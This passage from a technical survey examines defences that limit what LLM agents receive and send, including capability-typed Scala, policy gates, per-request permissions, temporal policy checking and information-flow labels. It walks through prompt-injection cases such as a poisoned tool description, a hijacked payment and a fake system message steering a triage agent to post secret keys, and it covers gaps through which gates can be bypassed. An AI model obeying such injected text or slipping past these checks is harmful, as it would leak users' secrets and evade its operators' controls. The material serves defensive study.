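An account that could read only the ticket table would have solved the problem. In September 2025, Supabase was planning access tokens limited to particular data. It had also tried adding warnings to query results and using models to detect dangerous text, which reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice was never to connect an agent directly to production data, which in effect puts all the real domain state outside the footprint.

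The exposure at Asana, a project-management software company, involved no attacker. UpGuard (2025), a security company, quotes from Asana's notice to customers. Asana released an MCP server on May 1, 2025. On June 4 it discovered a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to MCP users in another, and it took the server offline. It notified customers who might be affected on June 16. There was no sign that anyone had viewed another organisation's data.

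The notice cited a bug in Asana's code but did not describe it. An editor quoted in SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) attributes the exposure to incomplete enforcement of access controls, which let users see the types of data they were allowed to see, but from other customers. If so, the server returned permitted fields from the wrong records. A missing filter or a shared cache could have caused this.

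A fixed-slice test with two invented customers might have caught the bug. The tester would change one customer's tasks and check whether the other customer's tool results changed. A review of field names would have found nothing wrong, and a defence against prompt injection would not have helped.

### How much unneeded data agents pass on

In all three cases the tools could reach the wrong records. People are less likely to notice when a tool returns too many fields from the right record, because the agent still completes its task. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an agent app called Pokee. A user asked Pokee to find the payment date in a transaction log and e-mail the date to an auditor. The tool that read the file returned the whole transaction record, and the agent e-mailed all of it, including the user's credit card number and security code.

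To estimate how common this is, Lin and colleagues built a test environment from 6,675 tools in a public MCP directory. They mapped which functions could supply data to which others. The map had 107 functions and 608 chains from a source, such as a file reader, to a sink, such as an e-mail tool. For each chain, they generated five prompts asking the agent to send particular fields from a source that also contained others. Several models then voted on whether each transmitted field was necessary.

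| What they counted | Total | With unneeded data |
|---|---|---|
| Chains | 608 | 347 (57%) |
| Prompts | 3,035 | 1,158 (38%) |
| Fields sent in those 1,158 prompts | 2,756 | 1,803 (65%) |

The models' votes agreed well with human judgments in a sample of 400 prompts. About 97% of the fields they flagged were unnecessary, and they flagged 98% of the unnecessary fields. However, the 65% covers only prompts in which the agent sent at least one unnecessary field, so the share across all prompts must be lower. The paper's introduction wrongly describes the 65% as a share of all transmitted fields.

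Lin and colleagues measured what agents sent, while slice restriction concerns what they receive. Let $D_{total}$ be the data that the source returned, $D_{trans}$ what the agent transmitted, $D_{int}$ what the user meant to send and $D_{nec}$ what the task required. They define the over-exposed data as

$$D_{OE} = (D_{trans} \setminus (D_{nec} \cup D_{int})) \cap D_{total}.$$

Every over-exposed field therefore came from the source, so the unneeded data that the agent received must include all of $D_{OE}$:

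$$D_{OE} \subseteq D_{total} \setminus (D_{nec} \cup D_{int}).$$

The agent may have received much more than it put in the e-mail, so the figures are a minimum for how often tools returned unneeded data in these tests. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately put unneeded fields in the sources.

Slice restriction would still allow some of this over-exposure, because a role's footprint covers all its tasks. A payments agent might need card numbers only for refunds, but its footprint would include them during every task. Lin and colleagues suggest splitting tools that return many fields into single-purpose ones. The payments agent would then receive a card number only if it called the tool that returns one, although it could still call that tool when the task didn't require it.

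### Generating tools from a model of the domain

Writing narrow tools by hand for every role is slow and error-prone. A program could instead generate them from the domain's existing ontology.

In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in chemistry to turn papers about a class of metal-containing compounds into structured records. One agent generated MCP tools and prompts from ontologies. Another agent then read each paper and called the tools to record reagents, synthesis steps and products. It could create or change records only through these tools. If a call broke one of the ontologies' constraints, the tool rejected it and explained why, so that the agent could try again. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 30 papers.

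Their tools constrain what the agent writes but let it read each paper in full. In Agentic Redux, the meta-agent already does much the same job when it tests proposals against the invariants. But the technique could also restrict reading, using the fields listed in Sterling's definitions. For each field $f$ in a role's footprint, a script would generate one tool that returns $f$ from the current slice. If someone removed the field from the footprint, its tool would disappear the next time the script ran, so the tools would still match the declaration.

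An ordinary script is a better way to generate the tools than a model, because a model could write a tool that reads too much, and a person would have to check every tool. The script would still reproduce any mistake in the footprint, and it would generate only simple lookups. To count David's definitive tests in the past 90 days, for example, a developer would have to write another function by hand and pass it the claim history as an argument.

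### Languages that track what code may access

A programming language can check some handwritten code automatically. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system in which an agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools one at a time. A compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that could use something without permission.

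The method relies on capabilities, which Hardy recommended as the remedy for confused deputies. In TACIT, a capability is a value in the program, such as a file handle, that lets the code perform an action. Each function's type records which capabilities it can use. If a function writes to a file `f`, its type includes `f`. A *pure* function has no capabilities, so it can calculate a result but can't read a file, contact a server or send a message. An agent that needs files gets a capability for one folder that lasts for one block of code. The compiler rejects any program that would keep the capability after the block ends.

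Sensitive data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. Code may apply a pure function to the contents, but the result is also wrapped. If the agent prints a wrapped value, it gets only "Classified" and some asterisks, while the user sees the real value in a separate on-screen output.

This offers a way around the difficulty with David's tier. Suppose the software gave the billing agent the tier in a wrapper. The agent could write:

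```scala
val answer = tier.map(t => isCovered(t, claims))
```

Here `isCovered` is a pure function that applies the AHCCCS limits. The employee would see whether the insurer will pay, but the model would receive the same asterisks whatever the tier was, even though its program had used the tier. Because the answer would be hidden from the model, the agent couldn't act on it, for example by proposing to mark the claim as covered.

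Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections and added 11 requests in which the user tried to extract the secrets, for a total of 131 runs per model in each mode. The table shows how many runs revealed no secret.

| Model | Secrets in wrappers | Secrets as plain text, injections | Secrets as plain text, malicious users |
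|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 of 131 | 120 of 120 | 9 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 of 131 | 117 of 120 | 3 of 11 |

Sonnet resisted every injection even without the wrappers, so the injection tests showed little about the wrappers' effect. The difference was clearer with the malicious requests. The agents could still work with the secrets wrapped. Sonnet completed 99.2% of its tasks with wrappers and 83.3% without, although Odersky and colleagues think the lower figure may be an artifact of their time and turn limits. On AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, TACIT blocked every attack but one.

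Writing Scala did little harm to performance on other benchmarks. Three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better on simulated customer service than with ordinary tool calls, and MiniMax did 1.7 points worse at fixing software bugs. These tests measured how writing in Scala affected performance, but not how withholding data would. In the customer-service test, each Scala function returned the same fields as the tool it replaced. A function that cancels a flight, for instance, still returned the entire reservation. Capability tracking determines what code may access, but somebody still has to decide how much each permitted function returns.

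Developers could also use the language to check the tools. In Scala's notation, `A -> B` is the type of a pure function from `A` to `B`. If the clinic required every billing tool to be a pure function of the billing slice and the query, the compiler would reject a tool that opened a database connection. This would establish the condition on $T$ for all states and queries, which testing can't do. The code that computes the slice would still need database access, so a person would have to review that code, but not every tool.

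*Classifying Capabilities*, a later paper on the same feature of Scala, lets types refer to whole kinds of capability. A developer could then bar a function from all network connections without naming each one. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) includes a Lean proof of type safety for a formal model of the language, but not for the compiler that developers would run.

The guarantee has other gaps. A program could reveal a wrapped value through the time it takes to run, which TACIT isn't designed to prevent. Agents can also ask a separate, trusted model to summarise wrapped text, and the types can't establish that this model retains none of the text afterwards. Developers may mark library code as safe when the compiler can't verify it, but they must then ensure that it is safe themselves. The compiler also checks only the Scala program. If an agent starts an outside program,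 TACIT can only compare the command with a list of permitted ones, and Odersky and colleagues recommend running such programs in a sandbox for extra protection. Similarly, the clinic's compiler can't examine the code of an MCP server that another company runs.

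## Checking each tool call against a policy

Although the clinic can't inspect code on another company's server, it can check every call before its own software sends it. The simplest governance layer is a gate, which receives the tool's name and the arguments the model filled in, compares them with a written policy, and allows the call, denies it or asks a person. A gate works with any tool because it doesn't need the tool's code, but without the code it has no information about what the tool will read.

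### One call through the Agent Governance Toolkit

In April 2026, Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source gate of this kind. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) compares the toolkit's policy engine to an operating system's kernel, which controls how untrusted programs use shared resources. If the clinic put the toolkit between its billing agent and an MCP server, a call would go as follows.

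1. *Scanning.* Before the agent receives the list of tools, the toolkit checks their names and descriptions. In an example from Microsoft, a tool called "read_flie" has a description that tells the model to send all file contents to an outside address. The scanner gives it a risk score of 85 out of 100, and Microsoft suggests rejecting anything above 30.
2. *Interception.* When the model requests a tool, the software passes the agent's identifier, the tool's name and the arguments to the policy engine. The tool has not run yet.
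3. *Policy evaluation.* The engine compares the request with rules in a text file. One rule might allow certain tools, and another might limit web requests to 100 a minute. A default action covers requests that match no rule. If two rules conflict, the engine applies a strategy that the developer chose, such as letting any denial win.
4. *Logging.* The toolkit records the request and the decision in a log whose entries are linked by cryptographic hashes, which makes later tampering detectable.
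5. *Response inspection.* If the developer has set this up, the toolkit searches the tool's result for injected instructions, passwords and suspicious web addresses, and can remove them before the result reaches the model.

Only the last step examines the data the agent is about to receive, and it checks for dangerous content, not for fields outside a footprint.

The toolkit also plugs into Microsoft's Agent Framework, which Sterling mentions. In *Governance at the Speed of Agents*, Siddique (2026) describes a loan assistant with three tools, where the gate allows only the two that look up credit scores and rates. In another mode, an agent declares its planned actions, a person or the system approves them, and the toolkit checks each action against the plan. Under a setting called "soft block", an unplanned action still goes ahead, but the toolkit lowers the agent's trust score and sends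 an alert. That setting is unsuitable for slice restriction, because an alert can't remove data that has already entered the model's context.

Siddique also describes limits that cover several agents together. In the example, three agents with a joint limit of 100 calls make 40, 35 and 30, and the toolkit slows them down after they have made 105 in total. Sterling's meta-agent would have checked the total before deciding whether to approve the change that exceeded the limit.

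### How well it works and how fast it runs

Microsoft used 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid, to test how well models follow rules in their prompts. With only written safety instructions, the policy violation rate was 26.67%. Microsoft describes this as more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeding, which would be 12 of the 45. maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure* reports that the project's README gives a rate of 0.00% with the toolkit.

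The first figure is good evidence against relying on prompts alone. The second is less informative, because a program that blocks every call its rules forbid should score zero whenever the rules cover the attacks in the test. A clinic would also want to know how many attacks its own rules fail to cover and how many valid requests they block, which neither percentage measures.

The gate is certainly fast. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) reports these times per action.

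| What ran | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Action without the toolkit | 0.0005 ms | 0.0007 ms |
| Action with a policy check | 0.0086 ms | 0.0321 ms |
| Action with policy, trust and privilege checks and the audit log | 0.0690 ms | 0.4160 ms |

Microsoft advertises a 99th-percentile latency below 0.1 milliseconds, which is true of the policy check but not of the full set of features. Writing the audit log takes 68% of the median time with all features on. The tests ran in a single process on one Windows computer, with no network or disk access, usually 1,000 times after 100 warm-up runs. In a system spread over several machines, Microsoft expects each message between agents to take 5 to 50 milliseconds. This is still small compared with an LLM call, which typically takes 200 to 2,000 milliseconds, so speed is not a reason to leave out the gate.

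### What the toolkit does not cover

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, written before version 4.0 of the toolkit, acknowledges that the toolkit checks each action separately. If the policy lets an agent read a database and send Slack messages, the agent can read the customer list and post it in a public channel.

The toolkit's most important limitation here is that it doesn't govern the data that agents take in. It doesn't check whether an agent is authorised to see a retrieved document or enforce confidentiality labels on it. In Microsoft's example, a permitted search tool returns a confidential personnel document, and the agent summarises it in a permitted Slack message. Tracking data from the search to the message requires labels that stay attached to the data, as in FIDES, a research system from Microsoft.

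The toolkit also doesn't track which credentials an agent holds. An agent may still have an e-mail token from its previous task, or could keep access that only its old role needed.

Setup errors can disable the gate. The toolkit denies a call if policy evaluation fails, but it allows every call if a developer forgets to load any policies, and the dashboard may still show the agent as governed. A strict mode fixes this by denying any call that no rule allows. Someone also has to keep the rules up to date. According to a consultancy's assessment, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, most teams will probably find owning the policy files a bigger burden than the engine that enforces them.

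### Permissions compiled from the user's request

A policy file written in advance has to cover every task that an agent might get, so it tends to be broad. *ToolFence* writes narrower permissions for each request. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate LLM receives the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and lists what the task needs. Each permission names a tool, says how many times the agent may use it, and gives the allowed source for every argument:

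- An *attested* value has to match the user's request or a trusted record exactly.
- A *derived* value has to come from a particular tool's output in the current session.
- A *free* value is up to the model, because nothing sensitive depends on it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay, and a malicious web page causes the model to try to pay Mallory instead. The tool and the amount are the same, so an allowlist of tools would let the payment through. ToolFence blocks it because its monitor, which is ordinary code, compares the recipient with the one in the user's request. The monitor can accept derived values from a tool's output, but that output can never create a permission.

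If the list omits a step that turns out to be necessary, a second LLM, isolated from the agent, can approve a new permission. The monitor still checks the arguments of each call that uses this permission.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against two models, first with no defence and then with ToolFence.

| Benchmark | Where the attack is | Qwen3-max | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
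| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2 → 0.0 | 15.5 → 0.0 |
| ASB | Tool results and stored memories | 40.2 → 4.2 | 45.4 → 5.1 |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1 → 6.1 | 42.3 → 7.2 |
| AgentLAB | Several records, read over many steps | 76.3 → 29.4 | 82.1 → 38.3 |

The success rate on ordinary tasks fell by 1.0 to 4.3 percentage points. On 200 AgentDojo cases, the average time rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. The long attacks in AgentLAB were the most successful because they made a harmful action look necessary to the job, which sometimes led the reviewing model to approve overly broad permissions.

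Most of the protection comes from checking arguments. Removing this check raised the success rate of attacks on Llama in ASB from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the reviewing model hardly changed the attack success rate, but the agent completed fewer tasks under attack, evidently because the permissions fixed at the start were too narrow. It completed 35.8% of them, compared with 44.3% for the full system and 40.1% with no defence.

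In another test, the full set of checks wrongly accepted 5 of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's, so no comparison with the request could have caught them.

*ToolFence* is much more lenient about reading than about acting. The prompt for its per-call judge describes reading as low risk and says not to deny a lookup merely because the user didn't mention it. Reads are also exempt from the limit on repeated use. This makes sense for a defence against hijacked payments, but it conflicts with slice restriction. If an employee asks whether AHCCCS will pay for David's test, the answer depends on David's tier, so ToolFence would probably let the billing agent look it up because the task requires it. A footprint is instead based on the agent's role. A clinic could use both by offering the compiler only the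 tools and fields that the role's footprint allows.

### Policies that consult the database

Some rules depend on facts that appear in neither the request nor the tool call's arguments. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that refunds money only to the original payment method or a gift card. When an agent proposes a refund to a PayPal account, the arguments don't show how the customer originally paid.

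Their system, Agent-C, gets such facts through *projection functions*, which the tools' developers write. Each takes the tools' current data and the arguments of the proposed call, and returns one value without changing anything:

$$Q_i : T_S \times \text{Arg} \to \text{Val},$$

where $T_S$ is the data, $\text{Arg}$ the arguments and $\text{Val}$ the possible values. For refunds, a function called `payment_method_same` looks up the order and returns whether the payment method matches. The policy requires either that it return true or that the refund go to a gift card.

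Policies can also specify an order of events. Before an agent looks up an order, for instance, it must have identified the customer by e-mail, and the order must belong to that customer. To enforce this, Agent-C keeps a trace $\tau$ of all calls, with their arguments, their outputs and the values from the projection functions. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a logic solver to test whether

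$$[\![\tau]\!] \wedge [\![\Psi]\!]$$

is satisfiable, where $\Psi$ is the policy and the double brackets stand for translation into logic. In plain terms, it tests whether the agent could still finish without breaking the policy. If the policy says that an agent must close every file it opens, the agent may open one, because it can close the file later. Looking up an order before identifying the customer fails the test, because nothing the agent does afterwards can put that right.

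If a call fails the check, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. With open-weight models it can go back to the start of the faulty call, but with commercial models it has to send the whole prompt again.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the policy and Agent-C releases another call, the longer trace also complies. They assume that no other process changes the tools' data. In a clinic where employees update records while the agent works, a value could change between the check and the call, so the guarantee wouldn't hold. Running the check and the call in one database transaction would prevent this.

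Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. The table gives percentages without and with Agent-C.

| Model and setting | Followed the policy | Followed the policy and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
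| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |

In 17 further shop tasks, a simulated customer tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the forbidden action in 29.4% of runs on its own and in none with Agent-C.

The perfect scores follow from the theorem, provided that the translation of the English policy into Agent-C's language is correct. The gain in the last column is more interesting, because restrictions could have made the agent less useful. However, that column counts only tasks completed without a violation, so some of the gain may come from tasks the agent would have completed anyway, but by breaking a rule. The checks also increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B.

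Agent-C's projection functions resemble Sterling's projection of a state onto a footprint, but they supply data to the checker instead of the agent. This can leak information to the agent. Suppose a projection function reads David's tier, and the policy lets the billing agent mark a test as covered only if the tier allows it. When Agent-C refuses the call, the agent can infer that the tier has dropped. The refusal is an out-of-slice read, because a hidden field has affected what the agent receives. Under the slice rule, the functions behind a role's policies may read only fields in that role's footprint. A check that needs other fields belongs in the meta-agent, which can delay its answer or send it to a person.

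### A rule for the billing agent

The simplest policy for the clinic would forbid the billing agent from calling any clinical tool. This fails when several roles share a tool, so the rule also has to test the arguments. Brooker, in *Agent Safety is a Box*, shows how to do this in Cedar, a policy language that Microsoft's toolkit also supports. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, permits an agent to issue refunds only if the amount is below 500. A similar rule could limit which fields the billing agent requests:

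```
permit(
  principal == Clinic::Role::"Billing",
  action == Clinic::Action::"read_record",
  resource == Clinic::Gateway::"main"
)
when {
  context.input.patient == context.session.patient &&
  ["claimHistory"].containsAll(context.input.fields)
};
```

The agent may call `read_record` only for the patient the software set for this session, and every field it requests must be on a list that contains only claimHistory. Cedar denies anything that no rule permits. Here is what happens in four cases while the agent works on David's claim.

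| Patient and fields requested | What the tool does | Gate's decision | Does the agent stay within its slice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| David: claimHistory, tier | Does not run | Deny | Yes |
| Another patient: claimHistory | Does not run | Deny | Yes |
| David: claimHistory | Returns the claims by date | Allow | Yes |
| David: claimHistory | Sorts the claims by a severity score from the clinical notes | Allow | No |

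The last two requests are identical, so no rule about names and arguments could allow one and deny the other. The gate also wouldn't detect it if a tool ignored the list of fields and returned David's whole record. The rule also allows an empty list of fields, which is harmful if the tool treats it as a request for every field.

The gate still makes slice restriction easier. Without it, a tool's result $T(s,q,e)$ must depend only on the slice for every query $q$ that a model could send. If $A_r$ is the set of queries that the gate allows for role $r$, the condition becomes

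$$T(s,q,e) = t(\text{project}_D(s,r),\, q,\, e) \quad \text{for all } s, e \text{ and all } q \in A_r.$$

The billing and clinical agents can therefore share a tool that can return any field, as long as it returns exactly the fields requested. Without the gate, the clinic would need a separate tool for each role.

### Does a gate enforce "the same discipline"?

A gate alone does not enforce the "same discipline" at run time as the agent type does in the formal model, though Sterling states that a governance layer does. A gate limits what an agent may request, whereas the formal rule limits what it receives. These limits are equivalent only if each tool returns no more than the request implies, and the severity-sorted list shows how easily that condition can fail.

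The most useful addition is a separate database account for each role. If the billing tools log in with an account that can read only claims, the database won't return clinical notes, so a tool can't use them to calculate a severity score and sort by it. This protects against mistakes in the tool's code that a gate would never detect. It doesn't help if the claims table already contains the severity score, or if an outside company runs the tool with its own access.

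For those cases, the clinic needs a filter on results. The filter should copy only the permitted fields into a new result, rather than search for forbidden words, which would miss a paraphrase. It should also put the claims in date order, to remove any information contained in the original order. The filter would fit well in the response inspection in Microsoft's toolkit, but the clinic would have to write it.

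Checking tool calls against a policy works only if the agent can't bypass the check. In Brooker's design, the agent runs in an isolated environment that can send network traffic only to the gateway, which applies the policy. Microsoft's toolkit can run in the same process as the agent software, and Microsoft describes it as application-layer middleware, not operating-system isolation. An agent that can execute its own code might therefore reach a database directly unless something else blocks the connection. Brooker also notes that an agent must not be able to misuse a tool's access to do things the agent isn't allowed to do (the confused deputy problem), and thinks cloud services have largely dealt with this by strictly limiting each client's access. Those limits protect customers from one another, but they don't separate billing from clinical data within one clinic.

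When the gate denies a call, it should reply with a fixed sentence that depends only on the request and the agent's slice. The prompt builder has to obey the slice rule separately, because the check on tool calls doesn't cover text that the software writes into the first prompt.

With all these additions, Sterling's statement would be true of the clinic, but mostly because of the database accounts and the filter. The clinic could run the fixed-slice test on the combined system, as long as it compared denials as well as results.

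## Labelling data and tracking where it goes

A gate that checks each tool call separately can't stop an agent from reading a confidential file and later posting its contents. Information-flow control addresses this problem by labelling data and keeping the labels attached as the data moves through the agent.

### Label, combine, check

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the method in three steps.

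1. *Label.* The software gives every piece of incoming data an integrity label, such as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, such as public or private. Data is untrusted if an outsider could have written it.
2. *Combine.* Anything derived from labelled data gets the most restrictive of its sources' labels.
3. *Check.* Before a tool call, a policy engine compares the labels with the tool's policy and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. The policy matters most for sinks, the tools that send data out or change something.

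A confidentiality label can also be a list of people who may read the data. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered e-mails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who has also written, is curious about the figures but may not see them yet. A reply based on both e-mails may go only to someone who could read both:

$$\{\text{Alex},\text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex},\text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}.$$

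Marco isn't on the list, so the agent can't send Marco the reply without asking Alex. This prevents a leak even though nobody has attacked the agent.

The main system of this kind is FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft. Its labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound, written $\sqcup$. Let $\mathbf{T}$ and $\mathbf{U}$ stand for trusted and untrusted, and $\mathbf{L}$ and $\mathbf{H}$ for public and secret. Then

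$$(\mathbf{T},\mathbf{H}) \sqcup (\mathbf{U},\mathbf{L}) = (\mathbf{U},\mathbf{H}).$$

An agent that has read a secret company file and a public web page therefore has a context that is both untrusted and secret, although neither source was both. If the context holds messages $m_1,\dots,m_n$, the model's next reply gets the label

$$\ell(m_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(m_n).$$

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first requires trusted labels on any call with serious consequences, such as a payment, and on all its arguments. The second allows a call to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second policy alone wouldn't stop an attacker from steering the agent, but it would keep the attacker from receiving data they weren't already allowed to read.

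### The triage agent and the secret file

On May 20, 2026, Microsoft added an experimental version of FIDES to its Agent Framework. The launch post, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report that ends with a fake system message telling the agent to read `.env`, a file of secret keys, and post its contents as a public comment.

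| Call | Label of the result | Label of the context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allow |
| `read_file(".env")` | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Allow |
| `post_comment` with the keys | Does not run | Untrusted, private | Block |

The developer has declared that `post_comment` accepts only public data. The context is private by then, so the software blocks the comment or, if the developer has chosen that setting, asks a person whether to allow it. The agent's `write_file` tool can't run in an untrusted context, so the attacker can't use the agent to change the project's code either.

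According to the post's introduction, FIDES refuses `post_comment` while any untrusted content is in the context. In the walkthrough, however, the private label causes the block. An agent configured that way could apparently still post a comment of the attacker's choosing, such as a link to malware, if it had read nothing private. To prevent that, a developer would have to give `post_comment` the same rule as `write_file`.

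The agent did receive the secret keys, and only the public comment was blocked. Labels control where data goes and the slice rule controls what reaches the agent, so a clinic has reason to use both. If the triage agent's footprint excluded `.env`, reading the file would break the slice rule. The slice rule would not stop the billing agent from sending David's claims to the wrong insurer, but a label listing the permitted recipients would.

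Labels could also enforce a footprint if the software treated each agent's context as one more destination. The permitted readers of a field $f$ would be the roles that have it in their footprints:

$$\text{readers}(f) = \{\, r : f \in \text{footprint}(r) \,\}.$$

Suppose the billing and clinical roles may both read claims, but only the clinical role may read clinical notes. If a tool sorts claims by a severity score from the notes, the sorted list should be readable only by roles that may read both sources, which here means the clinical role. The software would withhold the list from the billing agent. This requires the tool, or whoever labels its results, to record that the notes affected the order.

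The same rule would expose declassification hidden in a derived field. Only roles that may see the number of days since a positive test could see the tier derived from it, unless someone explicitly made an exception. Agent Framework's built-in labels can't express these restrictions because its confidentiality levels are public, private and "user identity", none of which names a role.

### Data that nobody labelled

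The triage example works because someone labelled the contents of `.env` as private. According to the launch post, if the developer forgot to label them, the software would treat the result as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation gives a different default, untrusted and public, and says that an unlabelled tool therefore "fails closed rather than open".

That is true only of integrity. With the documented default, `write_file` would not act on the unlabelled data. But a forgotten label can still expose confidential data, because the secret keys count as public under both defaults. The context therefore stays public, and the agent can post the keys.

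The documentation also says that an item of content without a label is treated as trusted and public, and that a tool with no declared label passes on the combined label of its inputs. It's hard to tell which default a particular tool will get, so a developer should test the tool.

Developers can change the default confidentiality to private. Microsoft's general account of information-flow control similarly suggests a private label for the results of any tool that requires authentication, which would cover the clinic's database tools. An agent that had used one of these tools would then need approval to publish anything, but that seems reasonable for a clinic.

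The tool's provider can also supply the labels. GitHub's MCP server can now label data from public repositories as public and untrusted, and data from private repositories as private and trusted. With these labels, the agent's context in the Pacman attack that Invariant Labs staged would have become untrusted and private, and a policy could then have stopped the agent from publishing the owner's salary. The scheme assumes that nobody with access to a private repository would plant instructions there. The "private" label also can't distinguish between two private repositories with different members. To do that, the label would have to list who can read the data.

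### Hiding data from the model that plans

An untrusted label restricts everything the agent does afterwards, so it helps to keep untrusted text out of the context. In 2023, Willison proposed doing this with the dual LLM pattern. One model plans the work and calls the tools, but doesn't see untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The software stores the text in variables, and the planning model refers to them by name.

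CaMeL, a system from Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), takes the separation further. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the planning model turns the user's request into a program and never receives the values that tools return. The quarantined model interprets those values but can't alter the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool's policy checks this record. The drawback, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), is that the plan cannot depend on what the tools return.

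FIDES is more flexible. It hides a result only if adding it would make the context's label more restrictive. The planning model may still open a variable, but the context then takes on the stricter label. The planning model can also send the quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers. Suppose a user wants the agent to read three e-mails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting.

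1. The agent fetches the e-mails, and the software puts their untrusted text in a variable.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model whether any e-mail requests a meeting. The software forces the answer to be yes or no.
3. The planning model opens the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

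An attacker who wrote one of the e-mails can still cause a false answer or date, but can't get a new instruction to the planning model. FIDES records the type of an answer in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no, which carries one bit, and still reject untrusted free text.

In Agent Framework, hiding is on by default, although the triage walkthrough switches it off. With hiding on, the main model would never read the attacker's fake system message. The quarantined model might be fooled into writing a request to read `.env`, but it couldn't carry out the request because it has no tools.

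This setting hides only untrusted results. The walkthrough labels `.env` as trusted and private, so the main model would receive the keys in plain text if it requested the file for some other reason. The research paper's design would hide them because it uses both labels, but in their experiments Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data.

Hiding confidential data is the more useful half for slice restriction. The billing agent could pass David's tier to a coverage tool as a variable, similar to how TACIT lets an agent use a wrapped value without seeing it. The builder would have to remove the agent's ability to open the variable. Even a yes-or-no answer about the tier from the quarantined model would be an out-of-slice read, because that answer alone can reveal the relapse.

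### What it costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. The table compares FIDES with a basic agent, each run with and without the label checks. The last four columns give the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
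|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The attack figures exclude cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks but Costa and colleagues, after inspecting them, did not. In some of these cases, the policy had blocked the harmful call. AgentDojo had counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks.

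The zeros show that the checks work when the labels are right. Costa and colleagues used the benchmark's attacks, which real developers wouldn't know in advance, to mark every targeted field as untrusted, so no attack could come from a field they had wrongly trusted.

The checks cut the basic agent's average score over the four areas from about 84% to 42%, and hiding data raised it only to 50%. Some of this loss was unavoidable because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o mixed up variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

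Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that such comparisons are unfair because they assume an agent without label checks acts freely, when it would need a person to approve its actions to be safe. They therefore counted approvals. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals over the tasks it completed. Label checks reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES to 18.8, with similar completion rates.

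Their own system, Prudentia, tells the agent about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It completed 59.1% of the tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always asked. Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of data. If an e-mail contains a list of ten jobs, the person approves the e-mail once and the agent does all ten. This saves effort, but a careless approval authorises all ten actions.

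The AgentDojo benchmark is becoming less useful for measuring protection. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out of its evaluation because the strongest models now resist its attacks without any defence. AgentDojo still shows how many ordinary tasks a defence prevents an agent from completing.

### Why labels spread

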